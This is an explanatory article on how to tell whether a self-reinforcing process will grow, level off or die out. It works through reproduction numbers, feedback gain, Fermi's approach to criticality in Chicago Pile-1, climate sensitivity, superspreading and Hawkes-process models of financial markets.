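# How to tell whether a self-reinforcing process will keep growing, level off or die out, and how fast it is growing

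## What decides whether a self-reinforcing process grows, levels off or dies out?

A self-reinforcing process is one whose results help to produce more of the same. For example, interest added to a savings account increases the balance, which then earns more interest. Infections, rumours and nuclear chain reactions work in the same way. Such a process can grow for a long time, level off or shrink to nothing, depending on how much each round feeds back into the process compared with how much is lost.

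### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A feedback loop is a chain of causes through which a change affects itself. In a reinforcing loop, also called positive feedback, the change adds to itself. Whelan (1996), in *Beginner Modeling Exercises*, a self-study paper from MIT, suggests a simple test for recognising one by disturbing the system and following the disturbance round the loop. For example, an account that holds $10 at 10 per cent earns $1 a year. Depositing another $5 raises the yearly interest to $1.50, so the balance grows faster.

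In a balancing loop, a change sets off effects that counteract it. A companion paper on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a leaking balloon. As air escapes, the balloon shrinks and the pressure inside drops, so the air escapes more slowly, until the pressures inside and outside are equal.

A reinforcing loop can produce decline as well as growth. In *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, Richardson recalls an example that puzzled the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. At every step, each of two quantities becomes half of the other's previous value. A rise in either raises the other, so the loop is reinforcing. Yet if both start at 100, they fall to 50, then 25, then 12.5, and on towards zero.

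Richardson's solution is to consider the balancing loop alongside the reinforcing one. In a population, births form a reinforcing loop and deaths form a balancing loop. Combining them into one net rate, b, gives the equation dx/dt = bx, where x is the population and dx/dt is the speed at which it changes. The population grows exponentially if births outnumber deaths, which makes b positive, and decays if deaths outnumber births, which makes b negative. The births loop exists in both cases, so a drawing of it does not show the sign of b, which depends on which loop dominates.

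Ashford (1995), in *Unexpected Behaviors in Higher-Order Positive Feedback Loops*, found stranger exceptions, in which loops made only of reinforcing links decay or oscillate. These exceptions occur only when the starting values balance exactly. If two quantities that feed each other start at 1 and −1, both decay to zero, but if they start at 1 and −0.99, both soon grow rapidly. Each of these cases needs a negative starting value, so none can occur in a count of people or solar panels.

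### How much comes back

The **reproduction number**, R, is the average number of new units that each unit produces in one round of the loop. If each person with a cold infects two others, R is 2. In *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) describe R as a number of "cases per case" and report that epidemiologists usually expect an outbreak to continue if R is above 1 and to end if it is below 1. They also distinguish the basic number, which assumes that nobody is immune, from the effective number, which takes the population as it is. The effective number determines what happens next, and it changes as the process runs.

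R also applies to processes other than disease. Richardson gives the example of a firm that pays for new products out of the sales of old ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that each product sells for four years at $5 million a year, and that the firm puts a tenth of its revenue into development. Each product then provides $2 million for development. If developing a product takes two years at $1 million a year, each product pays for one successor, and R is 1. If development takes two and a half years instead, the same money pays for only 0.8 of a successor, and the firm shrinks even though its sales still fund development as before.

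For something that comes in amounts rather than units, **gain** is a more convenient measure. Gain, f, is the fraction of a change that returns after one trip round the loop. For example, if someone receives an extra $100 and spends $80 of it, whoever receives the $80 spends $64, and so on, the gain is 0.8. Total income then rises by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the original $100, or $500. Economists call this factor of 5 the multiplier. The loop is self-reinforcing, but income levels off because people spend only part of what they receive.

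The arithmetic for R is the same. Start with 100 units, let each give rise to R new ones and then disappear, and repeat.

| R | Units after 10 rounds | Units after 20 rounds | All units up to round 20 | All units ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | 12 | 891 | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 2,100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 259 | 673 | 6,400 | no limit |

The row for 0.9 deserves a second look. The process is dying from the first round, and it still turns 100 units into 1,000. A loop below the threshold amplifies without running away, and the closer it sits to the threshold the more it amplifies: tenfold at 0.9, twentyfold at 0.95, a hundredfold at 0.99. Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009), in *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, apply the formula to animal diseases that spill over into people. With R at 0.1 the average outbreak has 1.1 cases. With R at 0.9 it has ten, and some outbreaks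 are much larger, though neither disease can establish itself. (R above 1 is no guarantee either, since a chain with few cases can end by bad luck.)

Some infections persist in this state for years. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* lists monkeypox, Nipah virus and H5N1 influenza among those that spread in "stuttering chains". Every chain ends, and an outside source starts another. That source is an outside driver, an input that pushes growth but isn't produced by the loop. If an outside driver adds 100 units per round to the process with R = 0.9, the count climbs to about 1,000 and stays there. On a chart, this looks like healthy growth followed by a plateau.

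### How fast it comes back

R has no unit of time. Delamater and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the next cases will appear within a day or months later. Their timing depends on the **generation time**, the time that one round takes. For an infection, *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* defines it as the time between when a person caught the disease and when the person who infected them caught it.

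R and the generation time together give the **growth rate**, g, the proportional increase per unit of time. If every round takes the same time T, then

R = e^(gT), and so g = ln R / T.

The **doubling time** is ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.7 / g. Whelan's savings account, growing at 10 per cent a year, doubles in about seven years. A process with R = 1.1 doubles in a little over seven rounds, or about a week if each round lasts a day.

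The UK government's *Potential trajectories for COVID-19 in the next 6 months* (2020) put R in Britain close to 3 in early spring, with cases doubling every three to four days. By October R was 1.2 to 1.5, and doubling took two to three weeks. The formula gives a similar generation time for both periods, roughly five to eight days, so the slower growth came mostly from each patient infecting fewer people. In between, under the spring lockdown, R dropped to about 0.6, so each round of infections was 40 per cent smaller than the one before.

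Delays can therefore change how quickly a process grows or shrinks without changing its direction. In Richardson's firm, the time over which managers average revenue before setting a budget has this effect. A longer development time, however, also lowers R, because longer projects cost more.

### Two tests that share a threshold

So far we have compared R with 1 to see whether each unit more than replaces itself. This replacement test suits things that disappear, such as neutrons, patients or products on sale.

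Knowledge and technical efficiency are hardly ever lost. Once engineers have found a cheaper way to make a solar cell, they keep it. The stock therefore cannot easily die out, but its growth may speed up or slow down as it gets larger. The acceleration test addresses this by comparing the **total elasticity**, E, with 1. E is the percentage by which the speed of growth rises when the level rises by one per cent and outside inputs stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three regimes. As the level rises, the percentage growth rate falls if E is below 1, stays constant if E is exactly 1, and rises if E is above 1. The paper calls the third regime self-sustaining acceleration.

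Suppose the first doubling of a stock takes one year. If E is 1, every later doubling also takes a year. If E is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes nearly 23 years, but the stock still grows without limit. If E is 1.5, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days.

The two tests can give different results for the same process. A savings account always passes the replacement test, since each dollar becomes $1.10 a year later. It is exactly at the threshold of the acceleration test, because one per cent more money earns one per cent more interest, so the growth rate stays at 10 per cent. A body of technology with E at 0.5 is well below the acceleration threshold but never shrinks. Such cases are common. Cunningham and colleagues report that E is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has required ever more research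 effort from outside the loop.

People confuse the two thresholds because both are 1 and both sound like "sustaining itself". Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, note that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses "reproduction number" for a ratio that weighs feedback against the growing difficulty of research, although this ratio tests for acceleration and the name belongs to the other test.

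### How a balancing loop takes over

Whelan ends the savings lesson with a warning that no reinforcing loop runs for ever: rabbits run short of food, and the bank would fold before the account rivalled the national debt. That is surely right, but it gives neither the height of the limit nor the date. The simplest equation with a limit in it is the logistic:

dx/dt = ax − bx² = (a − bx)x

Here x is the level, a is the growth rate when x is tiny, and b is how fast the growth rate falls as x rises (this b is different from the one in the births equation). Growth stops when a − bx reaches zero, which happens at the **ceiling**, or carrying capacity, x = a/b.

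For example, a rumour spreads through a school of 1,000 pupils, with *a* = 0.4 per day and *b* = 0.0004. When ten pupils know it, nearly everyone they meet has yet to hear it, and the number who know grows by almost 40 per cent a day, or about four pupils. When 500 know it, half of all tellings reach someone who has already heard it, so the growth rate is only 20 per cent. But 20 per cent of 500 is 100 new pupils a day, the fastest the rumour ever spreads. When 900 know it, the growth rate is 4 per cent and only 36 pupils a day hear it for the first time.

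Both loops operate from the start. Richardson determines which one dominates by asking whether a slightly higher level would make growth faster or slower, which depends on the sign of a − 2bx. The sign changes from positive to negative at x = a/2b, half the ceiling, so the reinforcing loop dominates below that point and the balancing loop dominates above it. This is the inflection point, where the S-curve is steepest. The proportional growth rate, however, falls from the start, so a logistic process never passes the acceleration test, even early on when it looks exponential.

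A self-reinforcing process that has levelled off for years can still die out after a small change, and whether a new one takes hold may depend on how large it is at the start. Richardson considers a hunted species, such as right whales, that breeds poorly when its numbers are low. Under moderate hunting, the population settles at a stable level. There is also a lower, unstable level, and if numbers drop below it, the catch exceeds births and the population declines to zero. If hunters take a large enough share, the stable level disappears.

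### Five outcomes

The outcome also depends on what one counts. In the example with R = 0.9, the number of living units falls to zero, while the total ever produced levels off at 1,000. Similarly, when an epidemic runs out of people to infect, current cases fall to zero and the cumulative total levels off.

| Outcome | What happens to the quantity | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies out | Falls to zero | R stays below 1 | A stuttering outbreak |
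| Grows ever more slowly | Keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer | E below 1, no losses and no ceiling | A technology in which ideas get harder to find |
| Grows exponentially | Doubles at regular intervals | E equal to 1; R steady and above 1 | Savings at a fixed interest rate |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes less time than the last | E above 1 | Savings at a rate that rises with the balance |
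| Saturates | Approaches a ceiling and stops there | Growth rate falls to zero as the level nears the ceiling | A rumour in a school |

"Fizzle" can describe either of the first two rows. An outbreak that fizzles is over, with no cases left. But Cunningham and colleagues use "fizzling out" for growth with E below 1, where the level keeps rising without end. METR uses the phrase in a similar way for an acceleration in AI capabilities that stops, after which the capabilities would remain and might still improve. A forecast that a process will fizzle can therefore mean that it will vanish or that it will keep growing at a declining rate.

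## How can the strength of a loop be measured directly?

One way to find R or the gain is to chart the output and work backwards from its growth. Physicists can often measure the gain more directly by pushing the loop from outside by a known amount, measuring how much larger the eventual response is than the push, and calculating it from the ratio. This works while the gain is still below the threshold of 1, which is useful when crossing the threshold could be dangerous, as in a nuclear reactor.

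### Neutrons below the threshold

When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it may split and release two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape or are absorbed by other materials. Reactor physicists write the reproduction number as k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. At k = 1 the reactor is critical, and the chain reaction sustains itself.

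Below that point a reactor still contains some neutrons, because a few uranium nuclei split spontaneously. These act as an outside driver. The IAEA's *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019), a training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency, works through a case with 100 such neutrons per generation and k = 0.8. The first 100 produce 80, and another 100 arrive from the source, which makes 180. The next generations have 244, 295 and 336 neutrons, and the count creeps up towards 500, where it stays. The loop multiplies the source by the same factor as in the spending example, which reactor physicists call M:

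M = 1/(1 − k).

M is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Operators can calculate k from M, but a chart of M makes the threshold hard to locate because the line keeps getting steeper and M is infinite at the threshold. They instead plot 1/M, which equals 1 − k and falls from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.01 in the same three cases. They add some fuel or pull a control rod out a little, wait for the count to settle, plot the new point and extend the line to zero. The line reaches zero at the amount of fuel, or the rod position, at which the reactor will become critical.

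Operators rarely know how strong the source is. The U.S. Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* describes a method that doesn't require this information, in which operators plot the count rate before the first step divided by the current count rate. An unknown source strength changes the plot's vertical scale but not the point where the line reaches zero, as long as the source stays constant. In a worked example from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication*, the count rate rises from 42 to 83 per second as k goes from 0.9901 to 0.9950. A doubling of the count rate means that the remaining distance to criticality has halved.

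IAEA shows why it is dangerous to assume that another step of the same size would double the count again. If an adjustment doubles the count by raising k from 0.8 to 0.9, repeating it raises k to about 1.03, which puts the reactor past the threshold.

### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago used this method to build the first reactor, in a squash court under a sports stand in the autumn of 1942. They built it layer by layer as a pile of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium embedded in them. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the group left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile every night, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity every morning. The uranium emitted neutrons spontaneously, so the group needed no other source.

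However, the count at the centre rises as a pile gets bigger even if the materials would only just sustain a reaction in a pile of infinite size. In that borderline case, the count grows in proportion to the square of the radius. Fermi therefore divided the square of the pile's effective radius, r, by the count, A. The ratio r²/A would stay constant in the borderline case, but with better materials it would fall as the pile grew and reach zero at the critical size.

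Here are some of Fermi's figures. The last column shows where a straight line through each row and the row above it, if extended, would bring r²/A to zero.

| Layers | Counts per minute (A) | r²/A | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi put the critical point at about the 56th layer. The straight-line predictions were too low at first because the real curve flattens slightly, but it was safer to expect the critical point too early than too late. With 20 layers still to go, the prediction was off by only seven layers. The raw counts would have been much less helpful, because they show activity rising ever faster with no distinct change at layer 56.

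The measurements were also more accurate than the design calculations. According to the US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Those estimates relied on separate tests of each type of uranium and graphite lattice, which had put the multiplication slightly too low. The group stopped building after adding one more layer.

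During construction, strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the pile safely below the threshold. On 2 December the group took them out. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), based on interviews with the participants, describes how George Weil withdrew the last rod in steps. Each time, the counters clicked faster and the pen on the chart recorder climbed, then levelled off at a new, higher level equal to the source multiplied by M. Fermi correctly predicted each level. In mid-afternoon Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and this time the pen kept climbing. Fermi calculated the rate of rise several times on his slide rule, found it constant, and announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

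### Why the pile grew slowly enough to control

Fermi reports that with all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute, which is surprisingly slow. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,150 generations, and the IAEA gives the generation time for prompt neutrons, those released at the moment of fission, as around a ten-thousandth of a second. If all the neutrons had been prompt, the intensity would have doubled in about 0.12 seconds and grown a thousandfold in just over a second.

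A small share of the neutrons come late, because some fragments of a split nucleus are unstable and release a neutron only after a delay. The delay averages between a third of a second and 80 seconds, depending on the fragment. Physicists in Chicago had measured these delayed neutrons that spring. According to the Smyth Report, they placed 106 pounds of uranium oxide next to the target of a cyclotron, which was producing a stream of neutrons. They then switched the cyclotron off and filmed the dials of a neutron counter as the uranium kept emitting neutrons. About 1 per cent of the neutrons came at least a hundredth of a second late, and about 0.07 per cent came as much as a minute late.

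Such a small share of delayed neutrons can control the whole reaction because k was so close to 1. The share in uranium-235 is now put at about 0.65 per cent. Without it, the pile's k of 1.0006 drops to about 0.994, so the loop would have died out with prompt neutrons alone, and its growth depended on the delayed ones. An IAEA formula that includes the delay gives a doubling time of 68 seconds for k = 1.0006, close to what Fermi saw. The intensity changed even more slowly nearer the threshold. With one rod a centimetre from the critical position, Fermi found that it took hours to change much, so an operator could hold it steady by hand.

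This safety margin ends when k exceeds 1 by the delayed share, at about 1.0065. Above that point, prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves, and the power can multiply within a fraction of a second. A small increase in the strength of the loop then makes it grow much faster. The same could happen in any process with a fast and a slow route back to its starting point, if the fast route becomes strong enough to sustain the process alone.

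### Climate feedback

Climate scientists use the same formula for global warming. Extra carbon dioxide traps heat. The warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas. Melting ice exposes darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Both effects add to the warming that caused them.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, start from what would happen without any of this. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. Each degree of warming then adds further heating, which causes more warming, and so on. The total is

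warming = 1.2 °C / (1 − f),

where f is the sum of the separate feedbacks, with balancing ones counted as negative. If f is 0.5, the feedbacks multiply the warming by 2.0, to 2.4 °C. If f is 0.6, they multiply it by 2.5, to 3.0 °C, and if f is 0.7, by 3.3, to 4.0 °C. Feedbacks add up in f but not in degrees. For example, two feedbacks of 0.3 each would multiply the warming by only 1.4 if they acted alone, but together they multiply it by 2.5.

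The climate is harder to test than a pile of graphite because nobody can double the carbon dioxide, hold everything else constant and wait centuries for the temperature to settle. Researchers can do this in climate models, though, and compare parts of the result with observations. Roe and Baker cite two groups of models in which f averaged 0.62 and 0.70, corresponding to about 3.2 °C and 4.0 °C of warming. The push is well known, but the response comes partly from simulation, so f is less certain than Fermi's k.

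### Why the uncertainty has a long upper tail

Suppose the best estimate of f is 0.65 and the error is equally likely in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.13. These are the values Roe and Baker use for illustration. The best estimate gives a warming of 3.4 °C. One standard deviation below it, f is 0.52 and the warming is 2.5 °C, which is 0.9 °C less. One standard deviation above it, f is 0.78 and the warming is 5.5 °C, which is 2 °C more. Two standard deviations above it, f is 0.91 and the formula gives 13 °C.

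The lopsidedness comes from dividing by 1 − f. As f approaches 1, the divisor gets close to zero, and each further step in f adds more warming than the last. For small errors, the uncertainty in the multiplier is roughly the square of the multiplier times the uncertainty in f. If the feedbacks triple the warming, a small error in f becomes an error about nine times as large in the multiplier. This is true whichever feedback the error comes from. RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists, stressed this point because people often blame the long tail on clouds, which are hard to model. It also noted that papers from the 1980s had essentially the same result.

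Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would hardly reduce the chance of warming somewhat above the expected range. For example, with f at 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C is 18 per cent. Halving the standard deviation to 0.10 leaves that chance at 18 per cent. It cuts the chance of warming beyond 8 °C from 16 per cent to 2, but much of that probability moves into the 4.5 to 8 °C range.

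Zaliapin and Ghil objected in 2010 that the calculation treats f as constant, while the real climate is nonlinear and its feedbacks change as it warms. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, answered that the simplification was fully justified for the range they described and that nonlinearity could matter only for "exotic and improbable events". Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, maintained that reliable prediction is possible and needs both linear and nonlinear methods.

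Both sides are partly right. Between 2 and 5 °C, the lopsided shape follows from simple arithmetic, and only a large change in f would remove it. But a figure like 13 °C depends on f staying at 0.91 while the planet changes drastically, and I see no reason to believe it would.

Scientists have since narrowed the range anyway, from the 2 to 4.5 °C that Roe and Baker worked with. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Part of the improvement came from evidence about past temperatures, from the ice ages to the last 150 years, which constrains the total warming without requiring an estimate of f. The range still extends further above the best estimate (1 °C) than below it (0.5 °C).

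### Why positive feedback is not a runaway

Any f between 0 and 1 gives a finite total, as in the spending example. Positive feedback can therefore warm a planet by a limited amount, although many people take the phrase to mean heating without limit.

The physical reason is that a warmer planet radiates more heat into space. This is a powerful balancing loop, and the no-feedback figure of 1.2 °C already includes it. In the 2021 assessment, each degree of warming makes the Earth lose about 3.2 more watts per square metre, and the other feedbacks together offset about 2.1 of those watts, so f is about two thirds.

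For a runaway, the other feedbacks would have to offset all the extra heat the planet radiates as it warms, and keep doing so as it got hotter. This could happen if the air held so much water vapour that heating the surface no longer increased the heat escaping to space, as many planetary scientists think happened on Venus. In a less extreme case, f passes 1 only over a limited range of temperatures, and the climate moves rapidly until it reaches a different stable state, where f is below 1 again. A spreading ice sheet that reflects more and more sunlight could cause such a change.

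### Slow recovery as a warning sign

A loop near its threshold also takes a long time to settle, and this time can be measured. If someone disturbs a stable system once, a fraction f of the disturbance remains after one round, f² after two, and so on. The disturbance halves in one round at f = 0.5, in between six and seven rounds at 0.9, and in 69 rounds at 0.99. Fermi saw this in Chicago, where the intensity took "a rather long time" to level off when k was just below 1.

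This makes it possible to measure the gain without knowing the strength of the source, by pushing the system slightly, timing its return, and repeating as conditions change. If the recovery keeps getting slower, the system is approaching a threshold. Veraart and colleagues tried this in a 2012 laboratory experiment with cyanobacteria, microbes that shade one another from harmful bright light. The researchers gradually increased the light and occasionally removed some of the population. The population recovered more slowly as it neared collapse.

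Researchers often can't disturb a lake or a fishery on purpose. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review in *Nature* by Scheffer and colleagues, discussed using natural disturbances instead. A system that recovers slowly still carries much of one disturbance when the next arrives, so successive measurements become more alike and the fluctuations grow larger. In the simplest model, with random shocks of constant size, the variance of the measurements is 1/(1 − f²) times that of the shocks, or 1.3 times at f = 0.5, 5.3 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99. The review reported such patterns in models and records of ecosystems, past climates and other systems.

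These signs can appear without a threshold, and a system can collapse without showing them. Fluctuations, for example, also grow when the weather gets more violent, even if the loop hasn't changed. In 2012, Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold, picked out the ones that had collapsed by chance, and found that many of them seemed to show warning signs beforehand. Researchers who test the method only on famous collapses will therefore overestimate its reliability.

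Missed transitions are at least as worrying. Ditlevsen and Johnsen reported in 2010 that Greenland ice cores show no such warning before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably triggered them. A large enough shock can push a system into a different state even if it still recovers quickly from small ones. The hunted whales in Richardson's example could recover promptly from a slightly bad year and still disappear after one disastrous season. Slow recovery is good evidence in an experiment where someone controls the push, but much weaker evidence in a record of natural fluctuations.

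### When there is no push to measure

All these methods need a push of known size, or a repeatable one, and a response that observers can separate from everything else happening in the system. When both exist, researchers can measure the loop's strength before the system crosses its threshold. Such cases are more common than one might expect. For example, travellers who bring a disease into a country act as a push. If 100 imported infections lead to 400 cases in total, including the travellers, the multiplier is 4 and R is 0.75. If a loop has several links, such as price, sales and production experience, researchers can sometimes measure each link separately.

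The multiplier, 1/(1 − k), can't be used once a loop is above its threshold, because the response never settles. At k = 1.1 the formula gives −10, which is meaningless as a count of neutrons. Above the threshold, we can measure only how fast the process grows. Below it, the response does settle, but this can take too long to measure. At a gain of 0.99, the response takes about 300 rounds to get within 5 per cent of its final level. That is a fraction of a second for prompt neutrons, but three centuries for a loop that takes a year to go round, and the loop is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

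In technology and economics, the usual difficulty is that several influences change at once. A government may subsidise solar panels and fund research into making them cheaper in the same years, and analysts cannot observe what would have happened if it had done only one. They have only the historical record, in which luck or an outside cause can be mistaken for a strong loop.

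## Could chance or an outside push be mistaken for the loop?

Both chance and an outside push can be mistaken for the loop. When a process starts with only a few units, chance can end it even if R is above 1, or make it grow a lot even if R is below 1. When something outside keeps adding units, a weak loop can produce as many of them as a strong one. So neither fast growth alone nor an early end shows how strong the loop is.

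### How a chain above the threshold dies out

R is an average, and individual cases differ from it. With R at 1.5, one patient may infect four people and another nobody. If the first patient infects nobody, the outbreak ends.

The mathematics of this problem grew out of work by the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who wanted to know how often an aristocratic surname would disappear because its last bearers had no sons. His work led to a model called the Galton–Watson branching process, in which every unit produces a random number of new units, independently of the others and with the same probabilities in every round. Let p₀ be the probability that a unit produces none, p₁ the probability that it produces one, and so on.

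Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one unit eventually dies out. If the first unit produces nothing, the chain is already dead. If it produces one new unit, that unit's chain must die out too, which has probability q. If it produces two, both of their chains must die out, which has probability q². Adding up the possibilities gives

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

The right-hand side is the generating function, G, of the number of offspring, so the equation is q = G(q). One solution is always q = 1. If R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the extinction probability.

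Following the chain round by round shows why. The probability that it has died out after one round is G(0), after two rounds G(G(0)), and so on. If all patients are equally infectious and differ only by luck, the number of people each infects follows a Poisson distribution, for which G(q) = e^(R(q − 1)). With R at 1.5, the probability of extinction is 0.22 after one round, then 0.31, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.39. It keeps rising towards the smaller solution, 0.42, but never exceeds it.

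So about 42 per cent of such outbreaks die out without anyone doing anything, and more than half of those end in the first round. The share that dies out is 82 per cent at R = 1.1 and 20 per cent at R = 2.

Repeated introductions make extinction much less likely. At R = 1.5, the probability that five independent chains all die out is 0.42 to the fifth power, or about 1.3 per cent. The same calculation applies to a single outbreak with five current cases, since each case starts its own chain. Luck therefore matters mostly while numbers are small. At R = 1.5, the probability of extinction falls below 1 per cent once there are six current cases, but at R = 1.1 it does so only once there are 24.

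### Superspreading

Patients are not all equally infectious. In 2005, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues proposed in *Nature* that each infected person has an individual reproduction number drawn from a distribution, as *Different forms of superspreading lead to different outcomes* recounts. The number of people each patient infects then follows a negative binomial distribution, with the generating function

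G(q) = (1 + R(1 − q)/d)^(−d).

Here d is the dispersion, and a smaller d means fewer people cause most of the infections. (Epidemiologists usually write it k, which is unrelated to the k of a reactor.) With R at 1.5 and d at 0.1, about 76 per cent of patients infect nobody, compared with 22 per cent in the Poisson case. Those who do infect someone infect about six people on average. Most chains therefore end with the first patient, and a few grow very quickly.

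| R | One chain dies out (Poisson) | Five chains all die out (Poisson) | One chain dies out (d = 0.1) | Five chains all die out (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82% | 38% | 98% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 1.3% | 93% | 70% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 0.03% | 89% | 56% |

This difference affects how much we can learn from a failed start. A chain is certain to die out if R is below 1, but dies out with probability q if R is 1.5. Seeing one chain die therefore multiplies the odds that R is below 1 rather than 1.5 by 1/q. In the Poisson case this factor is 2.4, and five deaths in a row raise the odds about 79-fold, which is strong evidence for a weak loop. With d at 0.1, one death raises the odds by only 7 per cent and five in a row by about 40 per cent, which is very little evidence.

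Covid-19 seems to have spread this unevenly. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* compared the numbers of imported and local cases in different countries early in the pandemic. With R at 2.5, the best estimate of d was 0.1, so about 10 per cent of infected people may have caused 80 per cent of the infections. At those values, the chain of infections from a single imported case had an 86 per cent chance of dying out. A country could therefore avoid an outbreak for weeks by luck while the virus spread rapidly in a neighbouring country.

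The exact figure is much less certain. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites a systematic review in which estimates of d ranged from 0.01 to 0.72. If R is 2.5, the extinction probability for one imported case could therefore be anything from 47 to 98 per cent. Pozderac and Skinner (2021), in *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2 in the USA*, used differences in early growth between American populations to estimate how much infectiousness varied. They found that the most infectious 10 per cent of people caused over 81 per cent of new cases.

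### Why surviving chains look too fast

People rarely study outbreaks that ended after two cases or products that never sold. They study the ones that grew, and these had unusually good luck at the start.

The size of the error depends on the extinction probability, q. After t rounds, the average number of current cases across all chains, including the extinct ones, is R^t. If only a share 1 − q of the chains survives, those chains contain all the current cases, so in the long run they average R^t/(1 − q) each. At R = 1.5, that is 1.7 times R^t. At R = 1.1 the factor is 5.7, and with R at 1.5 and d at 0.1 it is nearly 15. This excess builds up early, and once a chain is large, it grows by a factor of about R per round.

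For example, suppose an outbreak began with one case and is still going ten rounds later. If R is 1.1 and infections follow the Poisson distribution, outbreaks that last this long have about ten current cases on average. Estimating R from growth of one case to ten in ten rounds would give 1.26 instead of the true 1.1.

The same thing happens below the threshold. With R at 0.9, about one chain in twelve is still alive after ten rounds, and the survivors average about four current cases. Anyone who looked only at the survivors would calculate an R of 1.15 and expect growth to continue, although every one of these chains will die out. Starting the calculation once the outbreak is already large removes most of this error, and including the chains that died out removes all of it.

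If some people are more infectious for biological reasons, a slowdown after a fast start may just mean that the early luck has run out. These people needn't catch the disease any earlier than others, and they can keep spreading it throughout the outbreak. A popular alternative explanation is that superspreaders catch the disease first and drive the early growth, leaving few superspreaders to infect later. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* accepts this for some infections, such as the recent mpox outbreak, in which people with many contacts were more likely both to catch the disease and to pass it on.

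### Separating outside events from triggered ones

An outside driver creates a different problem, because the events it causes may be hard to tell apart from those the loop causes. In the earlier example of imported infections, 100 travellers led to 400 cases in total, and officials could work out that R was 0.75 because they could count the travellers. Often the only data are a list of 400 events and when they happened.

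The Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes described in 1971, is a model for such lists. Seismologists use it for earthquakes, in which each shock can set off aftershocks, and those can set off more. The expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the rate at which events arrive from outside. Each past event, at time tᵢ, adds a contribution φ to the event rate that fades over time. The area under φ is the branching ratio, n, which is the average number of events that each event triggers directly, also called the reproduction number. Each outside event leads to a family of 1/(1 − n) events on average, counting itself, so n is also the share of all events that other events triggered. At n = 0.75, three of every four events come from the loop.

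You cannot work out n from the total alone. An outside rate of 100 a day with n at 0.75 produces 400 events a day, and so does an outside rate of 400 with no loop at all. The timing differs, though, because triggered events come in bunches. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) explains how this bunching affects the counts. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the variance of the number per day equals the mean. Triggering raises the variance, to 1/(1 − n)² times the mean when each count covers a period much longer than the loop's memory. For such counts, a variance four times the mean implies that n is 0.5, and a variance 25 times the mean implies 0.8.

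All of this assumes that μ, the outside rate, is constant. If it changes, events also come in bunches, and the calculation counts those bunches as effects of the loop.

### A dispute about financial markets

In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) used a Hawkes process to estimate how much of the movement in share prices is a response to news and how much to earlier price movements. They studied the E-mini future, a heavily traded contract on the S&P 500 share index, from 1998 to 2010. Their events were about 24 million changes in the midpoint between buyers' highest bid and sellers' lowest asking price. They fitted the model separately to windows of 10 to 30 minutes to keep the outside rate roughly constant within each window.

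They found that n was about 0.3 in the late 1990s and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. By this measure, more than 70 per cent of price changes in the later period were reactions to other price changes. They linked the rise to the spread of computerised trading.

They also compared two sharp price falls in spring 2010. On 27 April, prices dropped after a rating agency downgraded Greek debt, but n stayed within its usual range. In the "flash crash" of 6 May, n rose from about 0.72 to 0.95, and it was already unusually high shortly before the worst of the fall. They suggested that n might serve as an early warning, much as reactor operators watch how close the reactor is to the threshold.

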